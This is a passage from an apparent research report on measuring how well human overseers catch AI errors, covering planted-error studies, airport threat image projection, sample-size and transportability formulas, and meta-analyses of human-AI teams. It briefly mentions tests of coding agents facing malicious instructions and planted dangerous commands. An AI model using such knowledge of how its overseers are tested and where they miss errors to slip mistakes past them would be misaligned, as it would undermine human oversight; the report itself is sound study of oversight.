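A study could combine months of observation with a count of missed errors. Once the lecturer had set a standard, researchers could hide a few conversations with known faults in each week's reading, much as Evans and colleagues hid old mammograms in a hospital's workload. They could then check whether tutors who called the work a chore in week 12 were also missing more faults than they had in week 2. If eight tutors each read one such conversation a week, they would have 96 chances to catch a fault over the term, enough to detect only a steep decline.

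## What these studies cost and what limits their validity

Few of the seven cases combine realistic work with a firm ground truth. In the court, the hotline and the statistics course, researchers studied real decisions but could not easily tell which ones were wrong. Where researchers knew every error, they had usually planted the errors in an artificial task.

| Case | Who took part | Real work? | How researchers knew the errors | Duration | Main cost | Main threat to validity |
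|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experiment | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals | No, though the applicants were real | Applicants' measured performance | One online session | Recruiting participants | Nobody asked them to oversee the AI |
| Label experiments | Citizens, civil servants, teachers | No | Researchers wrote the cases | One short survey | Large samples | One encounter with a label instead of a system |
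| Court trial | Court Commissioners in Dane County | Yes | Later arrests and missed court dates | 30 months, plus two years of follow-up | Years of record-keeping | Selective labels, and perhaps very few officials |
| Software fault | Hotline staff in Allegheny County | Yes | Scores recalculated afterwards | August 2016 to December 2017 | Reconstructing old records | The fault did not strike at random |
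| Medical studies | Physicians and radiologists | In some studies | Biopsies, follow-up, planted errors | One session to several years | Specialists' time | Tests make disease and AI errors too common |
| Planted errors in coding | 1,053 paid testers and 36 programmers | No | Researchers planted them | A session or two | Participants' time | Little at stake, and errors of unknown realism |
| Months of observation | Eight tutors | Yes | They didn't, for lack of an agreed standard | Three months | Researchers' time | Too few people, and no count of missed errors |

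The study with mammograms hidden in a hospital's workload is an exception, because the radiologists were at work and the researchers knew which images showed cancer. Airports have used a similar method on a much larger scale.

### Fees and hours

Payments to participants are the easiest cost to find. In the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues paid 706 hiring professionals an average of €6.00 and 705 bankers an average of €4.40, about €7,300 in total. Applicants earned €5.80 on average, which adds €1,800 if that average covers only the chosen applicants and €3,100 if it covers all 528. Performance pay for almost 2,000 people therefore came to roughly €10,000.

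This leaves out participation fees, the polling company's charges and the researchers' salaries, which probably cost far more. Recruitment was also wasteful, because only about half of the 3,819 people who entered the two surveys gave usable answers, according to the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues. The rule against deception added to the expense, because the team also had to recruit and test real applicants.

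The tutor study needed few participants but took three months of meetings, workshops and analysis. Faas and colleagues also had to build the new interface features, for which they used Claude Code. Building a custom interface may soon take less work than observing people use it for three months.

### How many errors a study needs

Suppose an organisation thinks its overseers catch about 80% of an AI system's errors and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points. The number of errors it needs is

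n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.8 and 0.2 are the expected shares of errors caught and missed, and 0.05 is the margin of error. Halving that margin would require a sample with four times as many errors.

If 1% of outputs are wrong, the overseers must review 24,600 outputs to encounter 246 errors. At two minutes each, that takes 820 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. Somebody else also has to establish which outputs were wrong, and that may take longer than the review.

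Planting errors until 10% of outputs are wrong reduces the work to 2,460 outputs and 82 hours, and the researchers already know which outputs are wrong. But errors are then ten times as common as in real work, so overseers may catch a larger share of them than they normally would (the prevalence effect).

Testing whether a remedy works takes even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 85%, researchers need about 900 errors in each of two groups. If 1% of outputs are wrong, participants must review 180,000 outputs, which takes 6,000 hours. A small study of a training course or a new interface can therefore easily miss a worthwhile improvement.

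### Overseers who differ

The figure of 246 assumes that each error is a separate test, as if a different person reviewed each one. If one careful person reviews 25 of them, the 25 results partly repeat the same information. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. If each overseer meets m errors, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

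design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 25 errors per overseer and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The study then needs about 836 errors and 34 overseers. The table shows other ways to reach the same precision, with hours calculated assuming 10% of outputs are wrong.

| Errors per overseer | Design effect | Errors needed | Overseers needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
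| 1 | 1.0 | 246 | 246 | 82 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 344 | 69 | 115 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 836 | 34 | 279 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2,681 | 27 | 894 |

Adding errors can't make up for a shortage of people. With a ρ of 0.1, the study needs at least 25 overseers however many errors each one sees. Eight overseers would leave a margin of about 9 points even if they reviewed errors for ever. (This matters only for conclusions about overseers in general. A manager who wants to know how these eight are doing can ignore the design effect.)

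Anthropic avoided the problem by showing each of its 1,053 testers only one dangerous command, so each observation required a whole coding session.

### Threat image projection

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture. The software also records the added threats that screeners miss.

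Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags to measure performance, give screeners feedback, and make threats common enough that screeners keep looking for them. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

It is the most developed way to keep measuring how well people detect problems on the job. The screeners look for weapons rather than AI errors, but an organisation could add wrong AI outputs to its reviewers' work in the same way, as long as it withdrew any they approved.

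*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added a threat to 2.9% of images, which implies that the screeners reviewed more than 41 million images. No research team could pay for that much reviewing, but the screeners were already doing it as part of their job.

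The researchers wanted to know how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well in one half also did well in the other. This measure, called reliability, runs from 0, where differences between scores are entirely due to chance, to 1, where none are. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of around 0.7. This is acceptable for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

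A reliability of 0.8 required between 159 and 324 false threats per screener, depending on the half-year. Screeners saw 345 on average in six months, but many saw far fewer. In the last half-year studied, 82% of them had seen too few to reach 0.8, and nobody had seen enough for 0.9. An airport that uses six months of data to decide who needs retraining will therefore sometimes pick the wrong people. Even after 100 false threats, a hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

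Reliability fell over the four years because the average hit rate rose, which left less room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognize the pictures, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An early study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had recommended a large and representative collection of pictures.

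In the airport data, a reliability of 0.7 after 100 false threats corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.02. With that value, the earlier calculation would require only 15 overseers with 25 errors each, instead of 34 overseers. But screeners have all passed the same selection, training and certification, and reviewers in other jobs may differ more from one another. That would make the average harder to estimate and individuals easier to rank. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, about 21 planted errors per person would give a reliability of 0.7. If 2.9% of outputs contained a planted error and each output took two minutes to review, 21 errors would take about 24 hours of work, compared with 115 hours for 100.

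### False threats and real ones

To check whether the scores reflect the detection of real threats, Buser and colleagues compared them with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a smaller share than of the false threats. Screeners whose hit rate on false threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of success in the covert tests, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier evidence was less clear. In 2017, a team led by Mitroff, the psychologist who studied rare targets, found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

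The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following them over time, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners would catch, partly because some of the false threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners found 34% of them unrealistic, either because the threat didn't fit properly into the image or because they thought no terrorist would pack a weapon that way. The figure was 65% when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag.

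The method can also change how people search. Screeners may learn to look for badly fitted pictures instead of weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who only ever sees false threats may take the message that the software has added nothing to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests to counter this. The false threats also make dangerous items much more common, so the hit rate describes screening with the software switched on.

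A more basic problem is that the false-alarm rate is unknown. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so rejecting them was not a mistake. A screener can therefore score higher by rejecting more bags, as well as by getting better at telling which ones to reject.

Some airports use complete images of prepared bags, which staff can check for realism in advance. Some of the bags can be harmless, so the airport can also measure false alarms. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that this works only where screeners can't see the actual luggage. Many people who oversee AI see only a file on a screen, so an organisation could give them complete invented cases, some with a correct AI output and some with a wrong one.

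Continuous measurement can also test rules that rest on little evidence. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Organisations that limit the length of AI oversight shifts could plant errors to find out whether those limits help.

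### People who know that researchers are watching

People may work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where working conditions were studied in the 1920s. The hotline study avoids this effect because the researchers used old records. A silent observer, like the one at the tutors' meetings, may reduce it. Keeping the purpose of a test secret, as Anthropic did, prevents people from preparing for the test, but they may still be more careful in general.

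Staff may take more care when they know they are being tested, and this limits a study's validity more if the testing is temporary. The results of a two-week hospital test may not reflect how carefully staff work during the rest of the year. But if the hospital hides cases with known answers in the workload all year, as airports do with false threats, any extra care becomes part of the normal service and patients benefit from it. For a shorter study, an organisation could announce that tests will take place at some point in the year without giving the dates. Staff would then have agreed to the tests without knowing when to be especially careful.

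### Mistakes in the ground truth

Even a few mistakes in the ground truth can badly distort the measured hit rate in a study of rare errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an overseer catches 8 of them while rejecting 5% of the correct ones. The experts who establish the ground truth are right about 99% of the outputs. They identify all 10 errors but also wrongly mark about 10 correct outputs as errors. The overseer rejected only 8 or 9 of the roughly 20 outputs on their list, so the measured hit rate is about 43%, although the true rate is 80%.

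Planted errors avoid most of this problem, but they can't resolve disagreements about what counts as an error. The EU's AI Act has providers specify how accurate their systems should be. Laux and Ruschemeier note that overseers therefore seem to need to check the system against the provider's expectations. But Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, and it isn't clear whether an overseer must accept the provider's idea of fairness. If overseers don't have to accept it, one study could count a rejected output as a hit while another counts the same output as a false alarm.

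### Who lets researchers in, and what they publish

Researchers can study oversight in a workplace only if the organisation agrees. Faas and colleagues studied tutors at their own university, and Anthropic tested its own product. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared hiring methods inside a single Danish recruitment firm, but jobs were not assigned to the methods at random. An organisation that suspects its oversight is poor has good reason to refuse, since the results could embarrass it or help somebody sue. Oversight in the organisations studied may therefore be better than average.

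Selective publication makes this worse, especially when studies are small. Suppose 100 organisations have overseers who all catch 60% of errors. Each organisation tests its overseers with 25 planted errors and publishes the result only if they catch at least 18. About 15 organisations would pass by luck, and their published hit rates would average 75%. Readers could not tell that the true rate was 60% at every organisation. If each organisation planted 250 errors and kept the same 72% cut-off, almost none would pass.

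Registering a study publicly before it starts makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished, and so does an agreement that the researchers may publish whatever they find. Dane County's trial is encouraging because its final report appeared even though the score had no clear effect on later outcomes. Company studies need particular care, because outsiders can't know whether Anthropic, for example, would have published a result that counted against its product.

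### Errors that nobody may let through

Researchers can't let a wrong diagnosis reach a patient to see whether the doctor notices, so they need a way to cancel a planted error that the overseer misses. The airport software removes the fake picture it inserted, and neither the hidden mammograms nor the planted commands could cause harm. These safeguards work best when there is a delay before an output takes effect. If a system adjusts a patient's insulin immediately, for example, a planted error could do harm before anyone cancelled it. Researchers would have to test such systems in a simulator, so the studies would be less realistic in the deployments where misses are most dangerous.

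Planted errors also take up the overseers' time, and a low score can affect their jobs. The airport figures suggest that an employer should collect several hundred results before judging an individual, but that fewer are enough to judge a team or an interface.

### Models that change before the results appear

Gaube and colleagues list shorter and shorter development cycles among the difficulties of overseeing AI. These are also a problem for research, because a system may change before a study of it is published. The county had replaced the hotline's model more than a year before the study of the fault appeared, and the final report on Dane County came seven years after the trial began. Coding agents can change within weeks. Anthropic's August 2026 article includes an outside test of how well coding agents resist malicious instructions, which used the latest versions as of 17 July. By the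 time the article appeared on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of the safety check in its agent, and a footnote warned that this could change the results.

Sample size therefore affects whether a study finishes while the model is still in use. If the 34 overseers in the earlier example review outputs for two hours a day, they need about two months to encounter 25 errors each when 1% of outputs are wrong. With planted errors at 10%, they need less than a week. Planting errors makes it more likely that the study finishes in time, but it also makes errors unrealistically common.

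An organisation could keep the old model running until the study ends, but it may not want to withhold an improvement from its staff, and the supplier may discontinue the old version. Researchers could instead add new models during the study. *StudentBench* (2026), a two-month trial of AI tutors, added models as they became available and assigned students at random among those on offer. The same design would suit a study of oversight. Researchers would have to compare each new model with others used in the same weeks, because overseers gain experience during the study. They would also need more errors, since estimating hit rates for four models as precisely as for one takes four times as many.

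A model update can change how much human review a system needs, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that answer questions about patients' records and state how confident they are. A rule sends some of the answers to a clinician, and the researchers looked for the rule that needed the fewest reviews to make 76% of final answers correct. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach the target, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well clinicians review, which real reviewers might not meet. If those assumptions hold, a hospital with 1,000 such questions that switched from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, about a third more, to get the same share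 of answers right.

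## When a finding holds in another deployment

Studies of oversight are expensive, so most organisations will have to rely on studies done elsewhere. A hospital that reads how 27 radiologists did in a test must decide what the result implies for its own staff, patients and AI system. That depends on effect modifiers, the features of a setting that change a finding.

### What differs between deployments

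Whether a finding holds in another deployment most likely depends on the type and frequency of errors, the staff's skill, time, incentives, and authority to override the AI, and whether they know things the AI doesn't. Researchers know much more about some of these factors than others.

The type of error matters. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 1 of 12 hidden defects in one task and 9 of 12 in another. How often errors occur also matters. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged, without any AI, whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

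Time pressure can change how much people gain from an AI's advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. The system's answers improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell under all three time limits. In an earlier experiment with another set of faces, the effects of time pressure were not statistically significant, perhaps because people did so well alone that the system could add little. So an effect of time pressure found in a hard task may be very small in an easy one.

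There is less evidence on authority and incentives. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, and the tutors' feedback changed the learning assistant only once in three months. But no researchers in the seven cases gave some overseers more authority than others, or paid only some of them for catching errors, while keeping everything else the same.

Information the AI lacks probably helps a human overseer most when it bears directly on the AI's error. For example, a hotline worker who has just heard a caller describe an injured child can doubt a low risk score without understanding the model that produced it. An overseer who sees only what the AI saw has to judge the same evidence better than the AI did to catch an error.

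### How much reviewers differ

Police forces and passport offices use facial-recognition software that proposes matches for a person to check. A team led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six systems. Participants varied widely in skill, and high scorers were much more likely to judge similarity as the algorithms did, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, published by the University of Notre Dame, where a co-author works, reports that people who are better at recognising faces matched the AI's judgements at least 15% more often. Dobolyi concludes that an organisation needs "a measure of how good a person is at this task", just as it needs one for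 an AI model.

However, the study measured how far people agreed with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught. Someone whose judgments resemble an algorithm's may get the same pairs wrong. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the same faces tend to be difficult for both people and a real system. A very skilled reviewer could therefore be accurate overall and still correct few of the system's mistakes.

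In an earlier experiment, reported in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed participants a passport applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. Half of the sets included an older photograph of the applicant. The 24 Australian passport officers, who used such software at work and had been in the job for eight years on average, did no better than 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better than either group.

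Length of service does not identify the good reviewers either. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found very large differences between officers that were unrelated to their experience or training. Mueller and colleagues also cite a German study in which passport officers did outperform novices, but those with longer service did worse. Results for the same job therefore differed between two countries, and an employer would have to test its own staff to find out which result applies to them.

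### Reweighting by type of error

Some differences between deployments are easier to allow for. If two deployments differ only in their mix of errors, a formula can convert a result from one to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a theory of transportability, which specifies when researchers may apply a causal finding from one population to another. In their simplest example, researchers have tested a treatment on every age group in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. They keep the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. For oversight, the same rule is

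expected hit rate = sum over error types of (hit rate for that type in the study × that type's share of errors in the new deployment)

Suppose overseers in a study catch 80% of visible errors, such as a misspelt name, and 30% of hidden ones, such as a plausible but wrong date.

| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 70% of errors | 30% of errors | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% | 65% |
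| New deployment | 20% of errors | 80% of errors | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% | 40% |

An organisation that used the study's 65% hit rate would expect to miss 35 errors in 100, but would miss 60. To apply the formula, it only needs experts to sort a sample of its system's errors by type, which is cheaper than testing its staff. It can predict the false-alarm rate in the same way by sorting correct outputs. But if the new system makes a type of error that never came up in the study, there is no hit rate to put into the formula.

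### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the hit rate for each type of error is the same in both deployments, which is unlikely if errors are rarer in the new one. In the experiment with photographs, making mismatches rarer cut the hit rate from 75% to about 50%, a fall of a third. If both hit rates in the example fell by a third, overseers would catch 53% of visible errors and 20% of hidden ones, and the overall hit rate would be 27% instead of 40%.

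The formula can also fail if researchers sort people by something that only stands in for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is language skill, which may vary with age without affecting how people respond to a treatment. Years of service could stand in for training in the same way. Suppose trained reviewers catch 80% of errors and untrained ones 40%, however long they have worked. In the study, nine in ten long-serving reviewers have had the training, so long-serving reviewers catch 76% of errors. In the new deployment, only one in ten has had it, so long-serving reviewers catch 44%. An employer who sorted reviewers by years of service would wrongly expect the 76% to carry over.

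Predictions can also be wrong when the change under study affects the variable researchers use to group reviews. Suppose a study finds that people who see a new on-screen warning catch 70% of errors in slow reviews and 30% in quick ones. In the new deployment, 20% of reviews are currently slow, so researchers would predict that people will catch 38% of errors overall. But the warning may itself make people slow down. If it raises the share of slow reviews to 60%, they will catch 54%. The calculation requires the share of slow reviews with the warning in place, which researchers can't get from the organisation's existing records.

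In each of these examples, the organisation has to know why the two places differ. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two causal explanations that call for different formulas. They recommend drawing a diagram of causes and marking every one that might work differently in the new place. Leaving a cause unmarked means assuming it works the same way in both places, and if every cause is marked, nothing carries over from the study. This is more demanding than the usual list of threats to validity. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers prefer such lists because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

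A small local test can show that a finding doesn't carry over, if the difference is large. If an organisation plants 25 errors of each type and a different person reviews each one, the hit rate for each type has a margin of error of 16 to 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a hit rate of 30% from 60%, but not from 40%.

### What pooled studies find

A meta-analysis pools many experiments, so its result depends less on the peculiarities of any one setting. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

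People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23, so on average there was no synergy. These experiments measured overall performance, and usually not how many AI errors people caught, so they are more relevant to the most ambitious goal of oversight than to error detection.

The average includes opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI on their own, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team kept the design, interface, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy the same across several tasks.

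| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose between options or estimated a number (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text, the apparent gain (0.19) could be due to chance.

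The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. Few of these studies were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
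| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| AI explains its output | No significant effect | People gained more from AI |
| People and AI do separate parts of the task | No significant effect | Better results on both comparisons |
| Participants are crowdworkers, paid for small online tasks | No significant effect | They gained less from AI |

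The two analyses found similar averages, and in both, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. The results differ for several other moderators, which are factors that change the size of an effect. Newer AI may give more useful explanations, but the differences could also plausibly be due to chance, because the 2026 analysis tested many moderators without correcting for their number. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of the task, so it could easily have missed an effect. The 2026 synergy figure comes from a minority of the studies, because most didn't test the AI alone.

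### Why the average says little about the next deployment

The 2024 confidence interval, from −0.39 to −0.07, shows how precisely researchers know the average across experiments. A hospital needs to know what to expect in a single deployment, which could be far from the average. For this, statisticians use a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in one new, comparable study will probably lie. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

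prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects from study to study, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2 for a 95% interval. In the 2024 analysis τ² is 1.19 and SE about 0.08, so

−0.23 ± 1.98 × √(1.19 + 0.08²) = −0.23 ± 2.17

The prediction interval runs from about −2.4 to 1.9, or from a huge loss to a huge gain. Four times as many experiments with the same spread would halve the confidence interval but barely narrow the prediction interval, because it reflects real differences between settings.

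*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the share of comparable studies expected to show a benefit or harm large enough to matter. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 35% of comparable settings would show a gain of at least 0.2 over the better of people alone or AI alone, and 51% would show a loss of at least 0.2. The comparison with people alone is more encouraging, with a prediction interval from −0.6 to 1.9 and AI helping people in about 84% of settings under the same assumption.

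Knowing the strongest moderator doesn't narrow the range much either. Among the results where the AI was better alone, the average is about −0.5, but the prediction interval runs from −2.8 to 1.7. An organisation that knows its AI is better than its staff should therefore expect a loss from combining them, but can't rule out a gain.

Meta-analyses often report I² instead of τ², the variance of the true effects across studies. I² is the percentage of the observed variation that is not due to chance, and *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* warns that it doesn't show how widely effects vary. In the 2024 analysis, I² is similar for the comparison with the better of people or AI alone (97.7%) and the comparison with people alone (93.8%), but τ² is about three times as large for the first (1.19 compared with 0.40).

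According to *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, even a prediction interval covers a new study only if that study is "sufficiently similar" to be eligible for the same analysis. Most of the experiments in the pool gave people a fixed task and an AI suggestion. An officer who reviews a chatbot's conversations once a week does quite different work, so the interval may not apply to it at all.

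### Test, pool or compare

The case for testing every deployment is that only a local test includes the organisation's own staff, errors and rules, without anybody having to know which of them matter. Langer and colleagues argue that empirical tests can show whether oversight works, whereas a checklist may only create the appearance of compliance. The wide spread of results strengthens this argument. Suppose a hospital tests a system with 22 people in each of two groups and finds a gain of 0.5 over the better of people and AI, with a standard error of 0.3. The standard way of combining this with the 2024 analysis gives the pooled average a weight of

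0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 1.19) = 7%

The hospital's estimate would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45, so even its small test outweighs 106 experiments from elsewhere. But Langer and colleagues point out that such tests need experts and money, and that it isn't clear whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff. A poor local test may also be worse than a good study from elsewhere, for example if half of the AI outputs in the test are wrong, compared with 1% in actual use.

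Supporters of pooling can reply that a single deployment can't reveal what would happen under other conditions. A hospital where every radiologist has ten minutes per scan can't learn about two-minute reviews from its own data. Only a collection of studies varies enough to show which conditions change the results, and small local tests often mislead by chance. Langer and colleagues themselves expect that some requirements, such as those on explanations, will need high-quality meta-analyses. The average also matters more to a legislator than to a hospital, because a legislator writes one rule for thousands of deployments and wants to know what will happen across all of them. Two sets of studies with almost no overlap gave similar answers.

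Others judge transfer by how similar the work is. Faas and colleagues aim for transferability, which means describing the task and the job in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings apply to their own work. They don't claim that their findings about eight tutors hold for oversight as a whole. This approach works for findings that nobody can pool, such as why a task feels pointless. It also encourages people to think about causes, as Pearl and Bareinboim recommend.

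Faas and colleagues expect boredom to recur in live monitoring, but for a different reason. The tutors were bored by reading many similar conversations, while someone who watches a running system may have nothing to do for long periods. The researchers also expect overseers to doubt their impact wherever they can't see what their corrections change. Lack of contact with the people affected may matter less to staff who, like the tutors, meet them in other parts of their job. Other researchers could test these predictions.

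It is hard to decide which deployments count as similar. The hotel review and bird picture tasks had the same design, interface and level of AI accuracy, yet their results were opposite. A shared job title, like that of the Australian and German passport officers, is not enough either. Deployments therefore have to be compared on the factors that modify the result. In the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, that factor was probably whether people were better at the task than the AI.

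An organisation that can run a realistic test should trust the result over the average from pooled studies. If it can't, it should look for studies, from any industry, that resemble its own deployment in whether the human or the AI is better at the task, how common errors are, and what the staff know that the AI doesn't. Pooled studies are most useful for deciding which features to compare.

### What recurs and what reverses in the seven cases

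| Finding | Where it recurs | Where it fails or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI do worse than the AI alone | Hiring and lending, heart sounds while the system worked, mammograms in a test | Court Commissioners set less needless bail than the score would have |
| People defer more to an AI than to another source | Greek teachers, for harsh grades | No difference among Dutch citizens and civil servants; Danish doctors gave AI less weight |
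| Errors on the severe side get through more easily | Greek teachers with an AI's grade, inexperienced radiologists, perhaps hotline staff | Maryland judges accepted sentences that were too lenient for violent offences |
| People weaken a model's bias against a group | Hotline staff, and partly hiring and lending professionals | Dutch citizens followed bad predictions more for a stereotyped minority |
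| Experience or skill helps people catch errors | Radiologists, programmers with more Python skill | No difference for heart sounds or for frequent users of coding agents |
| People catch fewer errors as they go on | Testers approving commands | Programmers caught more in the second round |
| What people report is a poor guide to what they do | Hiring and lending professionals' reliance, programmers' confidence | Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness, compared within one person |

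The first finding has the widest support, but it holds mainly where the AI is better at the task than people are. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone in such experiments, but better than the AI alone where people were better at the task. The face-matching research fits this pattern. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners the answers of a system that made no mistakes on the test, and told them it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. None of the participants got every answer right. The Commissioners are only a partial exception, because the score recommended cash bail more often than they did.

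The third finding makes sense if overseers in many jobs, not only radiologists, think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But the hotline evidence for it is limited, and the Dutch experiments don't support it. An organisation could use the pattern to decide where to look first for missed errors, but shouldn't assume that its own staff show the same pattern.

Findings about deference to AI are the least consistent across deployments. Experience helps more consistently when it means skill at the particular task, as with the specialist face examiners, than when it means years in the job.

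The seven cases differ in almost every modifier at once. This makes a finding that recurs across them more convincing than one that recurs in similar laboratories, but it also makes a reversal hard to trace to a single cause. For example, feedback might explain why programmers improved while testers got worse, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. To find out whether feedback was responsible, researchers could repeat the planted-command experiment and tell a random half of the testers after each planted command whether they had missed it.

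## Whether findings carry over to other model types and licensing categories

In five of the seven cases, the system gives a single answer each time, such as a risk score, a grade or a reading of a mammogram. Many organisations now need people to oversee models that write text, or agents that carry out whole tasks. They also choose between models that a supplier hosts and models they can download. Regulators put some of the resulting systems into classes that have separate rules.

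### What the overseer has to review

A risk score is a single number, which the overseer can compare with a case file or with what a caller has just said. A generated text may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so the overseer often has to correct it instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. An agent takes a series of steps, and a mistake in one step may not be visible in the result.

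*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, gives the example of an agent that ranks possible sites for a clinical trial. The agent may read the trial plan and past enrolment figures correctly but fail to pass on each site's current capacity. The ranking still looks plausible, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking can't spot the omission.

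The share of outputs that are wrong also depends on what counts as an output. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of one another. The chance that a whole task contains no mistake is

0.99²⁰ = 82%

For someone who approves every step, 1% of the steps contain an error, while for someone who reviews finished tasks, 18% of the tasks do. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so these two overseers could catch quite different shares of the same agent's errors.

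The effects of intervening also differ between systems. A user who corrects an agent halfway through a task changes what it does afterwards, whereas a judge who overrides one defendant's risk score doesn't change the next defendant's. This difference affects testing, as Chatrath and colleagues show in their READY framework. Researchers can save an agent's answers once and use them to compare many review rules if people step in only after the agent has finished, but they have to run or simulate the agent again for each rule if people step in along the way. READY's own experiment covers only intervention after the agent has finished.

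The table shows which findings from the seven cases and the two large meta-analyses cover more than one type of system. A dash means that none of these studies tested the finding on that type.

| Finding | Scores, grades and other single answers | Generated text or code | An agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone | Yes, in the 2024 meta-analysis | Yes, in the 2026 meta-analysis | – |
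| What people report is a poor guide to how they do | Recruiters and bankers | Programmers' confidence | – |
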